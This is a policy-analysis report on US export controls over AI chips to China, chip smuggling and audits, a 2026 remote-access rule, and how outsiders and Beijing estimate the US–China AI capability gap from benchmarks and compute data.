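Company accounts showed roughly how much Nvidia earned in China, but never who ended up with the chips or what they did with them. Officials now get more detail about the few chips Nvidia is still allowed to sell there. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that an exporter of H200s must document the buyer's downstream users, disclose prospective remote users and send the chips through an American testing laboratory. But American officials have little power to check what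 happens to the chips once they are in China.

Some evidence suggests that buyers turn to smugglers when legal sales are restricted. After the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI used for its smuggling estimate. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. But Epoch AI assumes that just over half of the smuggled chips were B200s, which are far better than H20s and which Nvidia could not legally sell to China before April either. Many of the buyers may therefore not have been looking for a substitute for the H20.

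Front companies hide the buyer rather than the chips. In *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, Liu reported that a Chinese appliance maker wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, worth $120 million, and that a broker in Malaysia had it set up a shell company there. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes fronts in the United States, one of which changed its name after the government blacklisted its Chinese parent. Fronts also distort the figures for other countries, because a sale that appears to go to a Malaysian or American company may really go to a Chinese one.

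US intelligence can learn more when computing power is rented than when chips are sold. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and could monitor what the customer does, though cloud companies generally say they don't. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese developer rents from one of these companies because it cannot buy chips, there is no chip sale for the public to count, but American intelligence may gain a view of the developer's work.

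Chinese companies seem to be aware of this. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in third countries to American ones because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. Some take further precautions. Four employees of one Chinese company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives of training data, according to *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* (Tom's Hardware). The company had rented servers in Malaysia, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and then through a company it registered locally.

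American audits and licences do not cover Chinese-made chips. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and does not have to report its chip sales, so outsiders work from its statements and from guesses about factory output. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason, though not the only one, to buy Chinese-made chips.

### The records that controls create

Without export controls there would be no smuggling indictments, and Nvidia would have less reason to inspect its customers' warehouses. Foreign governments would also keep fewer records. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there. Later that year Malaysia began to require permits for shipping American AI chips onward.

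The permits led to at least two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport in 2026. In June, customs officers found 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, they stopped a $12.2 million shipment whose papers described it as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The permit rule produced new records, but it also gave shippers a reason to falsify the customs declarations they already had to file.

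False declarations of this kind could help explain why, as Juniewicz found, China records far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia records leaving for China. Exporters in Malaysia have a reason to disguise restricted servers, while importers in China have much less reason to do so because selling such chips is not illegal there. American controls therefore distort Malaysia's export records more than China's import records. Analysts can learn something from the difference, but not exactly how many chips it represents, since trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

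In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were easy to miss because the chips were parts of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Kondi also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

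Kondi warns that these figures almost certainly understate the problem, because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The shipments are worth about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case alone. The study therefore provides good evidence about who gets restricted chips and by what routes, but almost none about the total.

The controls may also deserve little credit for such discoveries. Without them, universities would still publish procurement notices and customs offices would still record shipments, probably more honestly. The controls mainly gave analysts a reason to search these records. They deserve more credit for what court cases reveal, because prosecutors can obtain private messages and internal company documents that no public record contains.

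Other traces turn up by chance or through technical work. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned chips that was later found in Shanghai. Researchers have also found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Chinese resellers that advertise restricted chips on their websites. These cases confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese users, but not how many.

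### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it can be to account for chips even when the buyer is known. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Grunewald summarises. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, but could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total.

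Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. If that meant 95%, about 6,800 chips would still be missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had counted every one. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips.

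Nvidia and Megaspeed also seem to disagree about the inspections. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Megaspeed had said in November that it cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both accounts could be true if they refer to different inspections.

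Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after direct sales ended, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). In November 2026 US authorities confirmed a criminal investigation of the company, led by the Justice Department, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply, as Shilov reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026).

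Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite this case. Without controls, nobody would have audited Megaspeed, and the public would know much less about its business. But Alibaba, one of the Chinese companies that rented Megaspeed's chips, could have bought them directly from Nvidia. Those sales would have appeared in Nvidia's revenue from China, without anyone having to search warehouses for the chips.

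Even a perfect audit would leave open who was using the chips. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found were outside China, but Chinese companies may have been using most of them.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to make rented and resold chips more visible to the US government. Three parts of the rule are relevant here.

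- **Remote access.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Those that already had them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
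- **Five countries.** Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. They do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but then they have to report the transaction.
- **Customer checks.** Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

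The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or 300 of the newer B200s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 50 times the threshold.

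If companies comply, the Commerce Department will get something close to a list of the large Chinese customers of foreign data centres that use American chips. It will also learn about most new shipments to the five countries. A company like Megaspeed would have needed a licence for each purchase from the start.

But the rule also gives Chinese companies new reasons to hide. A developer could rent from many small data centres, each below the threshold. That would be difficult for a big training run, because the rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one, but easier for running finished models, which a company can do in many separate places. A data centre could also claim that a customer is using its chips for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because the remote-access requirement does not apply to those systems.

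Tang and Tran warned in February 2026 that if renting became harder, some companies might buy chips instead, including smuggled ones. The rule, which is aimed at data centres abroad, could also have the opposite effect. Tan had predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, where American intelligence could see more. Many Chinese companies might stay away for that reason. The rule was only two weeks old in early December, so there was no evidence yet of which effect was larger.

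### Tracking chips and identifying customers

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would help the government find chips after export. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits would satisfy the bill. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips, so surprise visits would be much more useful.

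The toughest option in the bill is an automatic location check. The chip exchanges a signal with a computer whose location is known, and the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

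According to Tang and Tran, early versions of location verification can place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai but not northern Vietnam from southern China. Nvidia already has software that can show which country a chip is in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips. A smuggler might be able to keep a chip from replying, but the missing reply would give investigators a reason to look.

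The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

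The bill's best chance of becoming law is to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

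A location check cannot identify who is renting a chip, so cloud companies would have to identify their customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government regulate remote access to chips as an export, even when the chips are inside the United States. By May 2026 the House had passed it, but the Senate had not. Tan lists several ways around customer checks, such as shell companies, software that disguises a user's location, and splitting the work between data centres. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a job could be split ten ways, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. That would cover many more ordinary users and require cloud companies to watch them more closely.

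Closer monitoring could also make Chinese companies less willing to use American chips, and alternatives such as Huawei's would not report their location to the US government. Tang and Tran note that strict checks raise a country's fear of espionage and give it a reason to rely on its own compute.

### What officials know and the public does not

Most of the new information goes to governments. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the November rule could give officials a much better view of rented compute without changing any public estimate. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to one customer long before the indictment made the allegations public. When Malaysia announced its October seizure, officials refused to name the shipment's origin or destination (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*).

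Intelligence agencies presumably know even more, from intercepted messages, informants and their own satellites. Outsiders cannot tell how much more, or whether the agencies' estimates are accurate. Secret American estimates of Soviet missiles were badly wrong for four years, even though the analysts had sources the public lacked.

The difference matters because many people who act on beliefs about China cannot see secret estimates. AI companies decide how long to test a model, and most of their staff know only what is public. Poor public information can mislead them in either direction. Huang spent years insisting that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, and anyone who concluded that no chips were being smuggled would have overestimated the American lead in compute. Someone who assumes that every missing chip is in China, along with many others not known to be missing, could underestimate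 that lead.

### Would China's compute be clearer without controls?

If the United States had never restricted AI chips, there would be little reason to smuggle them. That alone would make China's total compute much easier to estimate. ChinaTalk gives a range for each of four sources of that compute. Smuggled chips make up about a sixth of its total but more than a third of the combined width of those ranges.

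The effect on renting would be smaller. Chinese companies would have some of the same commercial reasons to rent as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent even though they can buy any chip they like. China would still make its own chips, because it wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. It would probably make fewer of them, since Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia's best products.

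The controls have probably reduced public knowledge of how much compute China has, while improving knowledge of particular buyers and routes. The US government itself could know either more or less than it would have without them. It has lost an easy count of sales, but it has gained powers to inspect, prosecute and demand information that it would otherwise have had little reason to use.

Removing the controls now may not restore China's earlier reliance on American chips. When the United States allowed H200 sales, some researchers estimated that Chinese companies could buy almost a million, but only about 40,000 arrived. According to reports that Tang and Tran cite, Beijing warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and in some cases approved imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip and came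 with a tariff and intrusive conditions, so China might accept more chips if the United States offered better ones freely. But Washington has cut off supplies several times, and China's leaders may not want to depend on American chips again.

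## How well can outsiders measure the gap between American and Chinese AI?

Outsiders can estimate the gap between released models to within a few months, but they cannot measure the gap between the best models each side has built. Most careful estimates from 2026 put China four to eight months behind. In July some commentators put the lag at a few weeks because they relied on different tests.

### Counting back in months

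One method takes the best Chinese model's score on a test and finds when an American model first scored as high. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used this method to compare hacking skills. On 70 narrow tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

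A Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, so the estimated lag depends on which one it is compared with. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it between two OpenAI models, 4.4 months behind one and 5.3 months behind the other.

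That figure is backward-looking. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and projected that they would match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave that model to selected users in April 2026. That is more than twice the backward-looking lag.

Unreleased models are the main source of error in this method. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing of similar strength until Claude Fable 5 in June. For about three and a half months, the best American model was well ahead of anything outsiders could freely test. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked close partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models over legal uncertainty and the danger of misuse. If so, their caution made the American lead look smaller than it was, and people could then use the apparently small lead to argue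 against that caution.

### Combining many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 45 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best explains each AI model's results. The index can therefore compare AI models that did not all take the same tests.

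Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Its newest figure, from 29 May 2026, is an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

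The lag could have fallen from seven months to four without Chinese models coming closer in capability. The best American scores had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 8 points would equal a lag of about seven months. A lag of only four months suggests that the frontier was moving faster in 2026.

The scores are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a likely range of 141.0 to 147.2. At 14 points a year, that range spans about five months of progress.

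The choice of tests matters even more. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, against 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, while the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months came from an unofficial ECI score for the same model in the same week.

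Developers know which public tests people watch and can train their models to do well on them, so an index built from such tests can overstate general ability. This probably inflates every developer's scores, but it distorts the measured gap if some do it more than others.

### Tests by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. In its latest overall comparison, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind.

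CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public, and committed itself to the set before seeing the results. It then estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(difficulty − capability)]

When converted to a more familiar scale, the scores were 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about a 39% chance.

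The main source of error here is the test setup. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same limits on how much text it could process. This is fair in one sense, but it may penalise a model that works best with its developer's own tools or needs more text to reason. That is probably why CAISI's scores on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. As a check, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science test.

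CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the results. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Choosing the benchmarks in advance limits the room for bias, but outsiders cannot repeat the private tests.

CAISI's newest results cover only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026, updated 12 August) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The evaluators did not estimate the gap in months, and they based Kimi K3's overall score on a single benchmark.

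By November, investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded that a six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding in September that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview had come out five months earlier, so this example suggests a lag of five months instead of six. Counting from when Anthropic's staff first had the model, the lag is still more than six months.

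### Close on one test, far apart on another

CAISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
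| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

The first four rows alone make the models look nearly equal. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate them, but that does not explain the small gaps in science and software repair, where both models had room to improve. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the two tests whose questions are not public, so its developers may have trained it towards the public tests. But it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public platform, so it probably has some real weaknesses as well.

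Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. It beat Claude Fable 5 by 1,679 to 1,631 in a ranking of web-page code based on people's preferences, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, The Decoder reported. Some American models solved close to 90%.

News reports often turn such scores into a percentage gap, which is harder to interpret than a lag. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%. In July, TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited Bloomberg Intelligence, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave another record low, of around 3%. These figures cannot all belong to one series, because July's record low was higher than April's figure. Kimi K3's lead in the web-page ranking was also about 3%, but adding 1,000 points to both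 ratings would cut it to under 2% without changing anything about the models.

### Copied answers

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The House committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the only factor.

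A distilled model can do the tasks it passes, but its score is weaker evidence of how well its developer would do without an American model to copy. Distillation may also help most on the kinds of task that tests cover. The Decoder suggested distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking, which would make sense if American safeguards left few answers about hacking to copy.

If Chinese companies lose access to American chips and the outputs of American models, the lag could grow again. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

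### The DeepSeek shock

A Chinese model had already caused a much greater shock in January 2025. DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund, had published its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January it released R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step. Its technical report on V3 gave a training cost that soon became famous:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

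DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so the run would have taken about 57 days.

The figure was credible. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged roughly 340 trillion operations a second, about a sixth of an H800's peak 8-bit speed. This check still relies on DeepSeek's account of how much data it used.

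But the figure covered only V3's final training run, at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the cost of buying a cluster, and the further training that produced R1. DeepSeek put the cost of that further training at $294,000 in a *Nature* paper that September.

Many commentators treated $5.6 million as the price of catching up with the United States and compared it with the tens of billions of dollars American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

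V3 should have been compared with a single American training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls and had a commercial interest, but Epoch AI's rough estimates also imply that V3 used about an eighth as much computation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek was impressively efficient, but not a thousand times more efficient than its American rivals.

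Others thought DeepSeek was hiding its chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said it had about 50,000 H100s, but offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s and most of the rest were models made for China. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. In June an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review had found lawfully acquired H800s. None of this contradicts the training figure, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them.

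Later scores suggest that R1 was slightly behind the best released American models. Its ECI is 139.3, between those of OpenAI's o1 (142.7), released 34 days earlier, and o1-mini (136.6), released 130 days earlier. That gives a lag of between one and four months.

OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared. The version it released in April 2025 scored about 7 points above R1, and no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had passed o3 by the end of 2025. So the people who said the race was level in January 2025 were judging OpenAI by its released models, although it had already announced a better one.

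### Did the shock change anything?

The clearest effects on American policy were small. Several government bodies banned DeepSeek's app from their devices. Members of Congress cited the company when they called for restrictions on the H20, and the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that spring. But officials had discussed restricting the H20 before R1, and the administration relented within months. The shock may also have encouraged the government to measure the gap. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI's first published evaluation was of DeepSeek.

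American companies did not make the cuts in chip spending that investors had feared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring forward some releases. Four days after Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, but it had announced that launch before R1 came out. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download.

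Evidence that safety suffered is weaker. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time some testers had to check new models from months to days, and attributed this to competitive pressure. The same month OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Either could be a response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI, and no public evidence shows how much influence each had. The shock also cannot explain the government's looser approach to AI safety, because Trump revoked President Biden's main order on the subject on the day R1 was released.

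## How can a trailing state tell how far behind it is?

To estimate how far behind it is, the Chinese government needs to know how capable the best American models are and what its own companies can do. It can learn a lot about released American models and American compute, but it learns about unreleased models only when a company describes them, somebody leaks information or a spy gets in. China's smuggled and rented chips make the gap harder for Washington to judge, but they are not Beijing's main problem. Beijing probably knows its own compute better than any outsider does, though Chinese companies and local officials have reasons to misreport it.

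### What China can see of American AI

A trailing state's best evidence is the models its rival has released. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in China, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes Chinese programmers as fans of the company's coding tool, so developers there can run much the same tests as anyone else. They can also read American companies' published papers and the system cards, which are reports on what a new model can do and how it behaved in safety tests.

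Some Chinese developers study American models far more closely than a tester would. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American outputs. Anyone who collects answers for training also learns what the model can do. American companies are trying to block this copying, but stopping China from measuring their models will be harder, because testing a model takes far fewer answers than training another model on its outputs.

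American compute is also fairly easy to estimate. The big cloud companies are publicly listed and report their capital spending. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the survey by Everlyn and colleagues, tracks more than 5,000 data centres outside China and sells the results. A Chinese analyst could buy satellite images of American data centres, like those Cottier and Bye used to study Horinger.

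Even so, well-informed people in China may overestimate the American lead in compute. Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of talks at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit. Epoch AI's October figures put about seven times as much AI compute in the United States as in China. If Lin was comparing the two countries, even the bottom of his range was too high. But he may have been thinking of compute for research on future models. He said that American companies put a huge amount into this, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. The ratio for research alone could well be above ten.

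### What China cannot see

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. During that time, anyone who judged the American frontier by released models underestimated it. Anthropic then published test results and examples of the model's hacking skills but gave access only to selected organisations, most of them large American companies. OpenAI had likewise announced its o3 model months before releasing it.

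A rival can learn roughly how strong a model is from an announcement of this kind, but cannot check the claim. ChinaTalk found few Chinese commentators who loudly doubted what Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do, though one popular Chinese technology account read the announcement partly as a bid for pricing power.

Companies also choose what to announce. An article from the Chinese outlet Founder Park, translated by ChinaTalk, warned that if the best models are no longer sold, trailing developers will struggle even to find out how those models work. It also expected AI companies to become more secretive internally to prevent leaks. In that case, China would be less able to judge the gap as the gap became more important.

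It is just as hard to see how American companies use their models internally. A company whose best model speeds up its own research may pull further ahead without releasing anything. Satellite pictures cannot show this, because the same building could be serving customers or training the next model.

Leaks and espionage may give a trailing state some information about its rival's progress. In late March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the model itself. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026) says Semafor reported in June that Washington had restricted exports of Mythos partly because it feared that a group linked to China had gained access. If the group did gain access, it could have tested the model directly. But the report only describes an American fear, and even if the group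 had access, it might not have told anyone in the Chinese government.

### Does Beijing have a reliable count of its own compute?

The Chinese government should be able to count compute inside China better than foreigners can. State-owned telecom carriers own a third of the country's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and officials can question private companies such as ByteDance, which occupies about another fifth. The National Data Administration publishes a total for the country's compute, though it may leave out smuggled chips.

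Chinese companies have some reason to hide smuggled chips from their own government. Beijing has pressed them to buy Chinese hardware, so they may not want to admit how much they still depend on Nvidia. They may also worry that what they tell officials could leak to American investigators. But selling these chips is not illegal in China, and Kondi found some purchases in Chinese government procurement records, so Beijing probably knows about at least some of them.

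The same pressure gives companies a reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese chips. A company could buy enough Huawei processors to satisfy officials, report them as working, and do its important training on Nvidia chips. Even an honest count of Huawei chips could mislead officials if they relied on Huawei's rating of its best chip, since DeepSeek's researchers found that the chip performed below that rating.

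Everlyn and colleagues describe an oversupply of data centres in China, with high vacancy, alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. A local government that has backed a half-empty data centre would rather count it as capacity than admit it was a mistake.

These errors could cancel out in the total and still mislead planners. Suppose a province has 100,000 H100e of working compute, 30,000 of it smuggled. If companies leave out the smuggled chips and officials count 30,000 H100e of empty racks, the reported total is correct. But a planner who relied on the report would think the province had less Nvidia hardware than it does, and would expect 30,000 H100e of compute from empty racks.

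These arguments from incentives explain why a careful official would doubt the reports, but they don't show whether companies and provinces falsify them, or by how much. Beijing also has ways to check, such as monitoring electricity use, since an idle data centre draws little power and the state owns the grid.

Beijing has less control over the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that China's largest cloud companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. Beijing does not meter electricity use in Malaysia, so it depends more on what the companies report.

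A compute shortage is sometimes obvious without any count. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had surged and it was short of compute. That revealed a good deal about one popular company but little about how much compute China had in total.

### What Chinese developers and officials say about the gap

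Public statements from 2026 range from a gap that has almost closed to one that may be growing.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | The gap might still be widening. | To win support for research |
| January | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | A 20% chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years is "already very optimistic". | To argue for more compute |
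| January | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | The chance is "actually quite high". | To encourage Chinese researchers |
| Early 2026 | State media | The gap has "largely disappeared". | To show national success |
| June | Chi Zhang, Alibaba Cloud | China is "100 days behind" in frontier models. | To sell cloud services |
| September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Two American models bring serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. | To stress threats his ministry handles |
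| November | People familiar with Moonshot | Losing overseas compute could double the time between major releases. | To oppose the US rule, or to show that it works |

The January statements all come from the AGI-Next summit. Tang's is the most notable because Zhipu had just gone public and had a strong incentive to sound successful. He said China's open models made developers feel good, but most American models were closed and the gap had not narrowed as much as people imagined. His argument is better evidence that the size of the gap is uncertain than that the gap is widening, since a closed model could be only slightly better than an open one. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) also reported that speakers at the summit warned about the gap with elite American systems.

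Lin called the request for a probability a "dangerous question" and said that people were not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. If speakers feel pressure to be optimistic, his low number is more believable. However, he and Yao were predicting who would lead in several years, so they could have given different odds even if they agreed on the size of the gap in January.

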